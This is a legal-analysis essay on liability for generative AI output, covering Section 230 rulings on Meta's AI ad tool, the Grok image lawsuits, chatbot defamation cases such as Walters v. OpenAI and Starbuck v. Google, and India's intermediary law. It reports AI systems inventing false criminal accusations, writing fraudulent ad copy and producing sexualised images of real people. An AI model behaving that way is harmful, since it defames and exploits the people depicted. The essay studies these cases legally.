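A company has the strongest case for protection when its model adds nothing to what the user wrote. Suppose a chatbot repeats, word for word at a user's request, a sentence that accuses a named dentist of faking her degree. The user supplied the whole libel, and the model is no more its author than a typist is the author of a letter she retypes. Section 230 should protect the company just as it protects a website that displays a user's own post. The company might still lose on a very literal reading of the statute, because the model generated the sentence afresh instead of copying a stored file.

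If only the user sees the sentence, the dentist has probably suffered no harm, because libel requires publication to someone else. So the case matters mainly when the output goes straight to the public, as Grok's replies on X did. Readers would see the accusation under Grok's name and might think Grok had found it out itself. That impression alone probably doesn't defeat the company's defence, since Section 230 allows it to repeat other people's statements. The result would be different if the model added that public records confirmed the accusation, because that is a new factual claim.

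A company may also keep its protection when its model makes small changes to a user's text. Correcting grammar is like the spelling corrections in *Roommates.com*, and the statute's definition of access software includes the verb "translate". A model can also repeat material from its training data. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the Ninth Circuit protected only the publication of material that its author seemed to have offered for use online. A company might meet that condition if its model reproduced a public post, but not if it reproduced a private email.

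The request for a false news item about a teacher's arrest falls in between. The user supplied the accusation, and the model added details about a police station and a shocked headmaster. If the teacher sues over the bare claim that police arrested him, the company can say the claim came from the user. He can answer that the invented details are also false and make readers believe the rest. A court would have to decide whether making a lie more convincing materially contributes to its illegality. In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco considered that question in a case about advertisements.

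### *Bouck* and *Suddeth*

On 24 March Judge Richard Seeborg, who later let the Soelberg estate's suit against OpenAI go ahead, ruled in two cases about Chinese penny stocks. In both, scammers had bought advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that led people into WhatsApp groups, where the scammers talked them into buying a stock whose price then collapsed. Meta, which owns all three services, had asked Seeborg to dismiss both suits under Section 230.

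The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* were investors who had lost money. They alleged that the scammers had used three of Meta's advertising tools. *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes the tools in long extracts from the ruling. One chooses the images and layout, another mixes and matches the advertiser's own pictures and text, and the third, Advantage+ Creative, uses generative AI to add new text and images. The scammers allegedly ran at least 86 variations of ads featuring Savita Subramanian, a well-known Bank of America market analyst who had nothing to do with them.

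Seeborg relied partly on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement about "making 10% weekly returns". The tool repeated that promise and added lines of its own, including one that offered "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such language without the scammers' inspiration, but held that the language "is still the creation of Meta". He therefore refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

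The ruling in this case, which involved an embellished advertisement, shows how "in part" works in practice. The scammers were responsible for the fraud, but that didn't protect a company whose tool had allegedly written some of the false statements.

The evidence was thin, however, because the Reuters test showed what the tool could do but not which words it had written for these scammers. Seeborg didn't need more at this stage. Meta has to prove its Section 230 defence, so plaintiffs can survive a motion to dismiss by alleging facts that put the defence in dispute. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, observes that the court found participation in the illegality "relatively easily", and thinks company boards should take notice.

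Baran and colleagues object that Seeborg could have said that Meta contributed materially to the advertisements, without calling it their creator. The label affects liability, because a person who helps another commit a wrong usually has to know about it to be liable, whereas the creator of a false advertisement can be liable under federal law without any intent. The label does not affect Section 230 protection, because a partial creator loses it too.

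Judge Seeborg thought that Meta might have known in any case, because the advertisements were so absurd that a jury could infer knowledge from their passing Meta's review, even if only software had reviewed them. Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, finds this superficial because the judge never explained when a company knows what its software has processed, and that criticism seems fair.

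The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2026) were financial professionals whose names and faces scammers had used. John Suddeth, a Florida adviser, appeared in advertisements for a company whose shares lost about 90% of their value within minutes on 29 July 2025. The plaintiffs argued that the scammers uploaded the false material and Meta's algorithms then "developed" it by showing it to the people most likely to respond. Seeborg called this "nothing more than an averment of facilitation", meaning an allegation that Meta had helped the scammers spread their own content. He compared the case with *Dyroff* and *Grindr* and dismissed it, giving the plaintiffs 21 days to try again.

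The two rulings are consistent, because Meta allegedly wrote content in *Bouck* and only distributed it in *Suddeth*. Using AI doesn't by itself remove protection. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe Not the Posts* discusses *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which another judge of the same court let X keep its protection although it used generative AI to moderate posts. But nothing in *Bouck* or *Suddeth* shows that the two scams worked differently. The scammers who impersonated Suddeth may have used Advantage+ Creative too, and his lawyers complained that only Meta knew the full extent of its role. A plaintiff may lose because the company holds the evidence that would have defeated its defence.

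Other courts might not protect even the distribution. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the appeals court in Philadelphia treated a platform's algorithmic recommendations as the platform's own expression, which Section 230 does not protect.

### Why the *Bouck* plaintiffs lost anyway

Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* on 11 June. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 bars large class actions under state law that allege false statements in connection with buying or selling nationally traded securities. Congress passed it to stop investors from using state law to avoid the stricter federal rules on securities fraud.

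The plaintiffs had got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to create the false advertisements. Meta replied that, if so, they were suing over its own false statements to people who then bought shares, and the 1998 act barred the suit. The plaintiffs answered that the advertisements had only drawn them into the WhatsApp groups and had not mattered to their decision to buy. Seeborg said they were "trying to have it both ways", because the act applied if the advertisements mattered, and the claims failed on the merits if they didn't. In July another judge dismissed two similar suits for the same reason.

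The investors could still bring a federal claim, but Goldman doubts it would succeed. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that only the person with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it under the main federal rule against securities fraud. The scammers who placed the advertisements probably had that authority. So Meta might have written enough to lose Section 230 protection but not enough to be liable for securities fraud. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* takes the federal risk to platforms more seriously.

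The June ruling doesn't undermine the March ruling's reasoning. The 1998 act deals with securities, so it wouldn't stop people from suing over a useless medicine they bought after reading an AI-written advertisement. It also covers only suits on behalf of more than fifty people, so a single investor could still sue under state law if his losses justified the expense. But *Bouck* is a trial court's ruling on allegations, and no other judge has to follow it.

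### A defence to liability, not an immunity from suit

On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230, which lawyers often call an immunity, is only a defence to liability, not a right to avoid trial. The case arose from thousands of suits alleging that social media harms young people. Meta had appealed as soon as the trial judge refused to dismiss some of the claims. A party in a federal case normally has to wait for a final judgment before appealing, with a narrow exception for orders that a later appeal could not put right, such as an order denying someone a right not to stand trial.

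Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote that Section 230 does not grant immunity from suit. She reasoned that Congress says so plainly when it wants to grant that immunity, and that subsection (c)(1) only makes certain conduct lawful. Meta cited another sentence, which provides that "no cause of action may be brought" under an inconsistent state law, but Nguyen read it as a rule that federal law overrides state law. The Tenth Circuit, the only other appeals court to decide the point directly, had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

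Critics say she got the history wrong. Masnick and Beadon's *Section 230 stories* cites Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a book on the statute and argues that Congress added that sentence precisely to prevent litigation. It also cites the warning in *Roommates.com* that courts should resolve close cases in favour of immunity, or websites would face "death by ten thousand duck-bites". The digital-rights group EFF calls the result absurd.

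The effect on cost is easy to underestimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company faces a claim for $1 million, that taking the case through trial costs $3 million, and that an appeal costs $200,000. The trial judge has wrongly rejected the company's Section 230 defence, and there is an 80% chance that an appeals court will correct the mistake. If the company can appeal at once, its expected cost is

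0.2 + 0.2 × (3 + 1) = $1 million

If it loses at trial and can appeal only then, the expected cost is

3 + 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = $3.4 million

A rational company would then pay more than three times the value of the claim to settle a case it would probably win. Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, thinks Section 230 doesn't protect ChatGPT, but he has warned that AI companies face a "compliance minefield" if every risky prompt can lead to a long lawsuit.

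Early appeals also burden victims. The privacy group EPIC, which filed a brief in the case, notes that parties could prolong a case indefinitely by appealing each decision separately. Meta's appeal began in 2024 and ended in August 2026, and it settled only that Meta had appealed too soon. Companies can still ask for permission to appeal early, though the trial judge refused Meta's request in an earlier round.

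The ruling also still allows early dismissal. In September a California federal judge dismissed a suit over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in Google's app store under Section 230, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. Companies that host other people's material will often win early like this. A company whose model wrote some of the material is more likely to face a dispute about who supplied which words, and judges rarely settle factual disputes on a motion to dismiss. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the defence that early when plaintiffs say that AI tools contributed to the content. Blavin represented defendants in the August appeal, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate this trend.

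If a clear transcript shows that the user dictated the libel and the model repeated it, the company can ask for judgment before trial. In *Bouck*, the equivalent records would have been Meta's logs of what the scammers typed and what the tool returned.

### The Grok cases

By early December 2026 no court seems to have ruled on whether Section 230 protects xAI for Grok's pictures. The rulings so far have dealt mostly with procedure. The California class action has stayed in California, before Judge P. Casey Pitts (Law360, *DOE v. X.AI Corp. et al*, 2026). In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), Pitts let a businessman sue over advertisements that impersonated him, because Meta's tools might have contributed to what made them illegal. Another woman's suit is moving from New York to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images*, 2026). Three Tennessee teenagers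 also sued in California in March, and Miller's *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (2026) describes their case as a possible test of Section 230. Two Arkansas families also sued in July. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for these and other claims, according to the Minnesota Attorney General.

Section 230 seems less likely to protect the company for Grok's pictures than for Meta's advertisements. Meta's tool allegedly added some lines to a fraud that was already under way, while Grok made the whole altered picture. KQED reports that one of the California plaintiffs says Grok created and publicly posted at least six altered images of her within two days. The unlawful part of such a picture is the sexualised body, which is in neither the user's prompt nor the woman's photograph. Asking for a picture is also not quite like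 ordering a model to repeat a sentence, because the user only describes the image and the model has to make it.

The best precedent for xAI is probably *Carafano*, in which a dating site had written many of the words in a profile but won because a user had chosen them. A Grok user who types "put her in a bikini" has also chosen what makes the picture harmful. But the user in *Carafano* could see each prewritten answer before selecting it, while a Grok user sees the picture only after Grok has made it, and on X other people could see it at the same moment.

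xAI's free-speech arguments may also make it harder for the company to claim Section 230 protection. It has sued to block a Minnesota law, in force since 1 August, that bans services for making fake nudes of identifiable people. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) reports that a judge refused in September to suspend the law, finding no immediate and irreparable harm. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* says an appeals court has since put the law on hold. Minnesota argues that any free-speech right here belongs to Grok's users, not xAI. If xAI answers that the pictures are partly its own expression, it comes close to admitting that it is responsible for them "in part". It could avoid this by relying only on its users' rights.

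Pete Furlong, a researcher who worked on the *Garcia* case against Character Technologies, told Nolan that the company defended the suit under the First Amendment and did not invoke Section 230. He takes this as a sign that companies doubt Section 230 would work as a defence for chatbots. The New York plaintiff's case may show whether xAI shares that doubt. In Texas, the case will come under a different appeals court, which doesn't have to follow *Roommates.com* or the August ruling.

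## Who answers when the model invents a damaging statement?

Section 230 probably doesn't protect a company whose model invents an accusation, because nobody else supplied the accusation. Invented accusations are the clearest kind of content that comes from the model, yet companies still point to the user. They have argued that he didn't believe the answer, could have checked it, or manipulated the model into giving it. How well these arguments work depends on defamation law, which differs between countries and between American states.

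### What the victim has to prove

A defamation plaintiff in the United States has to prove that the defendant published a false and damaging statement about him and was at fault. *Publication* means only that someone other than the plaintiff received the statement, so a chatbot's answer to a single user counts unless that user is the plaintiff.

The degree of fault that must be proved depends on who the victim is. A private person usually has to prove negligence. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and the decisions that extended it, a public figure has had to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The public figure must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual balance of probabilities.

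The actual malice standard is hard to apply to language models because nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does, so nobody there knows that a particular sentence is false. The company does know that its model sometimes makes things up, and courts have to decide whether that general knowledge is enough. Victims can strengthen their case by writing to the company, because its staff then know about the specific falsehood.

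### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT couldn't open the link and made up a complaint instead, according to RBR's *AI Hallucination Not Defamation*. The invented complaint accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI. Judge Tracie Cason, of a county court in Georgia, first let the case go forward, then on 19 May 2025 ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

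Riehl's question was innocent, so the case depended on what he knew. He sat on the foundation's board and knew that ChatGPT makes things up, as Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) recounts. He had seen OpenAI's disclaimers, and he knew that the model's training data ended before the lawsuit was filed. Within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false. Cason held that a reasonable reader in his position could not have taken the output as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) adds that Riehl had admitted he didn't believe it.

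Walters also failed on fault and damages, according to Gibson Dunn (2025), the firm that represented OpenAI. He had argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could invent things. Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this output was probably false. According to Goldman's blog, her order implies that a company's efforts to reduce invented answers always rule out actual malice. That would go too far, since a company can work hard on accuracy in general and still ignore a letter about one man.

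The test concerned a reasonable person in Riehl's position, and Riehl was unusually well informed, so the ruling does not establish that warnings defeat libel claims in general. If a stranger considering Walters for a job had received the same summary, the warnings would have been OpenAI's main argument rather than one of several.

### *Starbuck v. Google*

The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements that its AI tools produced between 14 August and 17 October that year. They included claims that he had committed rape, had a criminal record and had shot a man in the leg. Two mentioned an ex-wife who doesn't exist. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as about Google's Bard chatbot, but Google had merged Bard into Gemini in early 2024. Bard's earlier falsehoods matter to the suit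 only as evidence of what Google knew.

Google said that Starbuck had misused developer tools to induce false output and hadn't disclosed his prompts. Its motion to dismiss, however, rested on publication, actual malice and damages. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied the motion in full on 24 July. She accepted Starbuck's allegations as true for that purpose, so her opinion leaves a great deal open:

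| Issue | What Adams held | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The complaint supports an inference that other people received the statements, and it needn't name them | Whether anyone did |
| Readers' belief | Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement | Whether a reasonable reader could have believed it |
| Disclaimers | There is no evidence yet of what they contained or who saw them | Whether they protect Google |
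| Actual malice | Starbuck's complaints make it possible that responsible staff knew | Who knew what, and when |
| Damages | His allegations of emotional distress are enough | Which state's law applies |
| Prompts | The court won't assume that he manipulated the model | What he typed |

Google also accepted, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams didn't rule on that question. Google did not raise Section 230.

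Some of the evidence she accepted is weak. Starbuck alleged that Google's AI admitted to giving falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and to having an "engineered bias" against him. Google objected that he was calling the AI a habitual liar while relying on its word. The objection seems right as a matter of evidence, because a chatbot doesn't normally have access to other people's conversations, and a model can easily invent an exact figure. A leading question can also prompt a chatbot to confess. But Delaware courts ask only whether a plaintiff could possibly succeed, a lower bar than the "plausibility" that federal courts require. *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026) describes Delaware's rules as unusually permissive, so a federal judge might have treated the same complaint more sceptically.

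Starbuck's stronger evidence is that he complained to Google. Its legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the AI produced any of the 22 statements. Adams hadn't seen the letters, and to win, Starbuck must eventually show that the people responsible for the AI's output knew of the falsehoods and did nothing. Unlike Walters, though, he has a way to prove that they knew.

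Adams distinguished *Walters* mainly because Cason had ruled after *discovery*, when each side must hand over evidence. Georgia and Delaware law also seem to differ on how the reader's reaction matters. Riehl's disbelief helped defeat Walters's claim in Georgia, while in Delaware it is enough that a recipient would understand the statement to be damaging.

### Google's search summaries

AI Overviews are summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that one of them showed potential customers a false statement that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, writes that the overview allegedly cited sources that didn't contain the accusation. She is one of Starbuck's lawyers, so she has an interest in how such cases are decided.

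Wolf River has better facts than the plaintiff did in *Walters*. The people who read the answer were customers with no special reason to doubt it, and a business can sometimes point to contracts it lost. If the court treats Wolf River as a private figure, the company will probably need to prove only negligence. The case was pending in February 2026, and there seems to have been no reported ruling on the merits since.

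In a similar dispute, a German regional court, LG München I (2026), issued a preliminary injunction against Google on 28 May 2026, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. When people searched for a Munich publisher's online shop together with *Betrugsmasche*, the German word for a scam, Google showed an overview that began with "Yes" and said the shop was known for dubious practices. The overview described subscription traps and linked the publisher to unrelated businesses. One of the cited sources, a law firm's article, didn't mention the publisher.

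The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because Google had summarised the search results in its own words and structure and added claims that none of the linked pages made. Only Google could influence the algorithms. The European Union's safe harbour for companies that host other people's content therefore didn't apply. The judges added that otherwise the publisher might have nobody to sue, because the websites had never made the accusation.

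The publisher had an easier task than Starbuck has. A German court can order someone to stop making a false statement without finding fault. Google, not the publisher, had to show that the damaging factual claims were true, and anonymous customer reviews weren't enough. The judges said that a duty to check an overview might arise only after a complaint, but they didn't have to decide this because the publisher had complained by letter, by email and through Google's form. They awarded no damages and rejected two of the publisher's requests, one of which concerned a claim the overview had never made.

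Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management. Under the judgment, Google may invoke freedom of expression, but its interest carried little weight here because the opinion came from an algorithm and the service is mainly a business activity. Security Management overstates the ruling when it reports that AI statements have no free-speech protection.

### When a disclaimer matters

Google argued before LG München I that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a statement even if further research would disprove it. It compared the overview, which carried no warning about its reliability, to a front-page headline that many people read without turning to the article. The judges also noted that the summaries would lose much of their value if users had to check each one against its sources.

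This does not directly contradict *Walters*. Cason was dealing with a man who had received repeated warnings and recognised the answer as suspicious, while the German judges were considering ordinary people who might glance at a search page. A warning should matter to the extent that it changes what readers take from the statement. A reader who sees "I cannot open this link" beside a summary of the linked document can tell that this particular answer is worthless, but she learns almost nothing about whether her builder is a fraudster from "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of every page. A newspaper would hardly escape liability for a libel by printing on its front page that some of its stories may be wrong.

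### Neutral, leading and engineered prompts

The search in Munich paired the publisher's name with the word for a scam, so it was not neutral. A *neutral question*, such as "who is this man?", leaves any accusation to the model. A *leading question* suggests the accusation without asserting it. An *engineered prompt* is written to obtain the false statement, for example by telling the model to assume that the man is guilty.

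Companies can fairly say that a leading question makes a false accusation more likely. But careful people ask "is this company a scam?" before paying a stranger, so any company whose chatbot answers questions about businesses should expect the question. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people ask a chatbot who a certain builder is, and 0.1% of the answers falsely call him a fraudster. Another 200 people ask whether he is a fraud, and 30% of the answers say yes. The false accusation then reaches 10 people who asked a neutral question and 60 who asked a leading one, and many of those 60 were probably deciding whether to hire him.

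When a user asks a leading question, the model is what turns it into an accusation. In the Munich case, Google's autocomplete had suggested *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") to people who typed the shop's name, so Google supplied part of the question as well as the answer. Later overviews for the same search warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious business, which shows that the question didn't dictate the answer. The judges still thought that the original text might come back.

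The same court considered engineered prompts more directly in a copyright case. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had reproduced them, sometimes with invented verses, when GEMA's lawyers asked simple questions such as what a song's chorus was. The judgment of 11 November 2025, published as *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because it had chosen the training data, built the model and controlled the copying. The judges said that control could pass to a user who "provokes" an output, but these prompts were simple and specified no content, so the user was not the one who copied the lyrics. An appeal is pending, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

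The prompts were slightly more elaborate than that suggests. For some of the tests, GEMA's lawyers used customised versions of ChatGPT, with instructions describing it as an expert that knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them in full. They also switched off web search. OpenAI might reasonably call this engineering, but the instructions contained none of the lyrics, and switching off the search helped show that the words came from the model rather than a website. On this reasoning, responsibility depends on whether the prompt supplied the unlawful content, not on how much preparation went into it.

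A case against the music generator Suno, also decided by LG München I (2026) on 31 July 2026, involved much more preparation. GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in the original lyrics, the title and a style of music. They entered the same prompt 176 times for the song "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and chose for the trial the recording that showed the copying most plainly. The court still ordered Suno to stop. The claim was about the music, and the prompts had specified no melody, harmony or rhythm.

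Repetition has a different effect in a libel case. If a man asks a neutral question about himself 300 times and gets one false accusation, he didn't put the accusation into the model by repeating the question. The result gives him a rough estimate of how often the accusation appears, about one answer in 300. If 30,000 other people asked the same question under similar conditions, perhaps 100 of them read it. But he can't prove publication with his own 300 attempts, because nobody else saw those answers.

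The company's argument is strongest when the user dictates the accusation, because he supplied the false claim himself and the answer doesn't deceive him.

### Why prompt logs decide these cases

A screenshot of an answer may not show the user's prompt or the earlier conversation. Cason could rule for OpenAI because she had detailed evidence about a single session, including the link, the warnings and how quickly Riehl realized the answer was false. Most disputes will involve many conversations, and the company holds the records of nearly all of them.

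In *Starbuck*, the plaintiff should be able to produce his own prompts, while Google has everybody else's. If Google's logs show that other people asked neutral questions and read that he is a rapist, it would matter little whether he had manipulated the model in his own sessions, because the model made the accusation without his help. If the logs show that only he received the 22 statements, his claim fails for lack of publication, even if all his questions were neutral. Answers that people received after his letters arrived are better evidence of actual malice than earlier ones.

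The logs could also help him find witnesses. He alleges that two people, whom he hasn't identified, approached him about false claims they got from Google's AI. His lawyer conceded at the hearing that she would eventually have to name them and have them questioned under oath.

Courts have ordered AI companies to disclose such records. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give The New York Times and other copyright plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identities removed. A random sample suits a copyright case because the plaintiffs want to know how often a model reproduces their articles. It would probably miss most conversations about one little-known person, so a libel plaintiff needs a search for his name. That search could expose what other people privately asked about him, and removing their identities would hide possible witnesses.

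Even a complete transcript may not show whether the prompt caused the accusation. To rerun the prompt under the same conditions, an expert would also need the model version, the hidden system prompt, the settings and any web pages the system retrieved. Google's overviews about the Munich publisher changed within months, and only Google could reconstruct the old ones.

Victims often have none of this. In Munich, Google wouldn't admit that the disputed overviews had appeared, although its own system had generated them. The publisher relied on emails with copies attached and on a printout of a results page. The judges accepted this evidence for a preliminary order, but an American plaintiff seeking damages for what other people read will usually need the company's records as well.

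## Does Indian law treat an AI company as an intermediary?

Whether a company that runs a chatbot or an image generator is an intermediary under Indian law remains unsettled, although India's government has already regulated such companies as if they were. India's safe harbour, Section 79 of the Information Technology Act 2000, protects only an *intermediary*, which roughly means a person who handles electronic records on behalf of someone else. An American judge who applies Section 230 asks who created the unlawful part of an output, but an Indian judge must first decide whether the company is an intermediary.

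### The statute

Section 2(1)(w) of the Act defines an intermediary, "with respect to any particular electronic records", as a person who, on behalf of another person, receives, stores or transmits the record or provides any service with respect to it. Its examples include telecom companies, web hosts, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafés. Because the definition applies to "any particular" record, a company can be an intermediary for one record and not for another. A newspaper's website may be an intermediary for its readers' comments but not for its own articles. Similarly, an AI company could be an intermediary for a photograph that a user uploads but not for the altered picture that its model sends back.

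Under Section 79, an intermediary isn't liable for "third party information" that it hosts or makes available, on these conditions:

- Either it only provides access to a system that carries or stores other people's information, or it does not initiate the transmission, select the receiver, or "select or modify the information contained in the transmission".
- It exercises due diligence and follows the government's guidelines. The current ones are the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules 2021, usually called the IT Rules.
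- It has not conspired in, aided or induced the unlawful act.
- It quickly removes unlawful material once it has "actual knowledge" of it or the government notifies it.

The Supreme Court of India narrowed the last condition in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015). It held that a company gains actual knowledge only from a court order, or from a government notice based on grounds for which India's constitution allows limits on speech. The court reasoned that if any complaint were enough, companies would have to judge for themselves which of millions of requests were justified. On this reading, letters like the ones Robby Starbuck sent to Google would not give an Indian intermediary actual knowledge.

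### Testing a chatbot against the conditions

A chatbot company can hardly claim that it only provides access to other people's information, so it would have to show that it doesn't initiate, select or modify. It can probably manage part of this. The user starts the exchange by sending a prompt, and the answer goes back to the user. (An agent that decides by itself to email a stranger would be a different matter.)

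The "select or modify" condition is much harder for the company to meet. The legal publisher Chambers describes it as a bar on editorial control and thinks AI-generated content is unlikely to satisfy it. A language model selects every word of its answer, and an image generator that undresses a woman in a photograph makes the modification she objects to.

The argument for the company is that the user selects the output. WebJosh's *Digital jurisprudence in India, in an AI era* describes the view that generative tools are "conduits" for prompts, because a different prompt gives a different output. Others compare chatbots to search engines, which the Act lists as intermediaries. Bar and Bench's *Generative AI* sets out a version in the Act's terms, in which a model can't generate anything of its own accord, so the AI is a resource, the company provides it, and the user is the *originator*.

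The text of the Information Technology Act gives some support to the view that the user is the originator of AI output. Section 2(1)(za) defines an originator as a person who sends, generates, stores or transmits an electronic message, or who causes any of these things to happen. Someone who types a prompt causes a message to be generated. But the company's system generates it, and the definition doesn't limit a message to one originator. The definition excludes intermediaries, so a judge must decide whether the company is an intermediary before deciding whether it is an originator. The Act's explanation of "third party information" is also circular, because it means any information that an intermediary deals with "in his capacity as an intermediary".

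Section 11 of the Act may resolve this circularity. It attributes a record sent by an information system to the originator if the originator programmed that system "to operate automatically". OpenAI, not the person typing a question, programmed ChatGPT in this sense. But Parliament seems to have had electronic contracts in mind, and a company could argue that a detailed prompt is a kind of programming.

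*MySpace v. Super Cassettes* (2016) seems to help AI companies. The Delhi High Court held that a website did not modify users' information when its software changed the format of their videos and added advertisements, because the process was automatic and altered the format but not the content. An AI company can also argue that no employee chose the words of an answer, but its model does produce the content. If automation alone were enough, a company could keep the exemption while its software rewrote everything its users posted. The same court was stricter with Google in 2023, holding that Google took an active part in its advertising business and couldn't rely on Section 79 if the advertisements infringed trademarks.

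As in the United States, a company is in the strongest position when its model adds nothing, for instance when it repeats a sentence that the user dictated. The two countries' tests could give different results when the model adds something harmless. In the case of the false news item about a teacher's arrest, an American court would ask whether the police station that the model invented helped to make the item unlawful. Section 79 has no such test, so on a literal reading the company loses its exemption if its model selects or modifies anything, even if the harmful part came entirely from the user. *MySpace* suggests that Indian judges wouldn't always read it so literally.

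Whether a platform is an intermediary also depends on whose model it offers. An article on Mondaq distinguishes platforms that run their own AI from platforms that only host or give access to a tool that another company developed and operates. The hosting platform may remain an intermediary even if the tool's operator is not one.

### *IndiaMart v. OpenAI*

Indian courts have barely addressed whether an AI company is an intermediary. The closest thing to a ruling is a Calcutta High Court decision of 20 May 2026, in a case where it was the plaintiff who wanted the company treated as one.

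IndiaMart, an online marketplace for businesses, complained that ChatGPT left its listings out of answers while giving working links to other platforms. It argued that ChatGPT was an intermediary and so had to obey rule 3(1)(n) of the IT Rules, which requires intermediaries to respect citizens' constitutional rights. IndiaMart said this requirement prohibited discrimination.

Justice Ravi Krishan Kapur refused an interim order. According to SCC Online's *Is ChatGPT an Intermediary or an Originator Under India's IT Act?*, he held that OpenAI was not an intermediary, that ChatGPT was not a search engine and that its response was that of an originator. He also called the classification "a complicated and vexed question" of law and fact, which the court could decide only at the final hearing, after technical and expert evidence. SCC Online presents his holding on OpenAI's status as provisional,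 and the two statements are hard to reconcile otherwise. Bar and Bench explains the view by distinguishing hosting or linking to other people's material from generating new material.

The decision is therefore weak authority. Kapur also had reasons that did not depend on the classification. He found that no law compels a private business to benefit another, and that ChatGPT had published nothing false or deceptive by leaving IndiaMart out. He also observed that Parliament wrote the Act for a world in which only humans or legal entities could originate messages, which is a reason to be cautious about applying either label to a chatbot.

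The provisional view freed OpenAI from a duty that applies only to intermediaries, but it would hurt the company in a libel case. If ChatGPT falsely told an Indian user that his neighbour was a convicted thief, the neighbour could cite *IndiaMart* to argue that OpenAI originated the accusation and had no exemption.

### The notice to X

When Grok began undressing women in images on X, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) proceeded as though Section 79 applied. It wrote to X on 2 January 2026, after the opposition MP Priyanka Chaturvedi raised the matter, and gave the company 72 hours to report what it had done. The ministry demanded a technical, procedural and governance review of Grok, including its prompt processing, outputs, image handling and guardrails, according to LiveLaw's *Union Govt Writes To X Corp Over Alleged Misuse Of Grok AI*. It threatened X with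 "the loss of the exemption from liability under Section 79" if the company did not comply, as quoted in Rediff's *Govt Orders X Review of Grok Over Explicit Content* (2026).

That threat made sense only if X had an exemption covering Grok's pictures. But the ministry also asked how the system turned prompts into pictures, which is a question for whoever makes the pictures. Lokmat Times quotes the ministry's complaint that X's acts and omissions were undermining "the statutory due diligence framework applicable to intermediaries". The ministry was therefore holding X to an intermediary's duties for pictures that X's own chatbot had produced.

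X could have argued that Grok was just another account holder whose posts it hosted. LexisNexis' *IT Ministry orders X to 'audit' and cease morphed pictures of women* (2026) notes that Grok belongs to a separate AI firm in the same group and has its own account on the platform. The argument would have been difficult to defend, since the group had built Grok into X.

In public, X took a different line. According to LexisNexis' *X tells IT Ministry it is 'in compliance' with Indian law* (2026), a senior official said on 7 January that the company had insisted it was "in compliance". Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns* adds that X said it was ready to act against users who generated objectionable content. The ministry wrote again because X hadn't explained what technical safeguards would stop the misuse. Acting against users follows from the pen argument, but the ministry wanted changes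 to Grok itself. Its secretary, S. Krishnan, warned that platforms could not escape their responsibilities simply by pleading safe harbour.

However, the ministry can't withdraw the exemption by letter. Section 79 is a defence, so a court decides whether it applies when somebody sues or prosecutes the company. There seems to be no report of an Indian court deciding whether it covers Grok.

### The amendments of February 2026

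On 10 February 2026, India's IT ministry (MeitY) amended the IT Rules to cover AI-generated material, and the changes took effect ten days later. *Summary Note* (2026), by the law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas, calls the timetable aggressive. The drafters may have been rushed too, since MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published on 26 February, corrected two passages that cited India's new code of criminal procedure without the new penal code.

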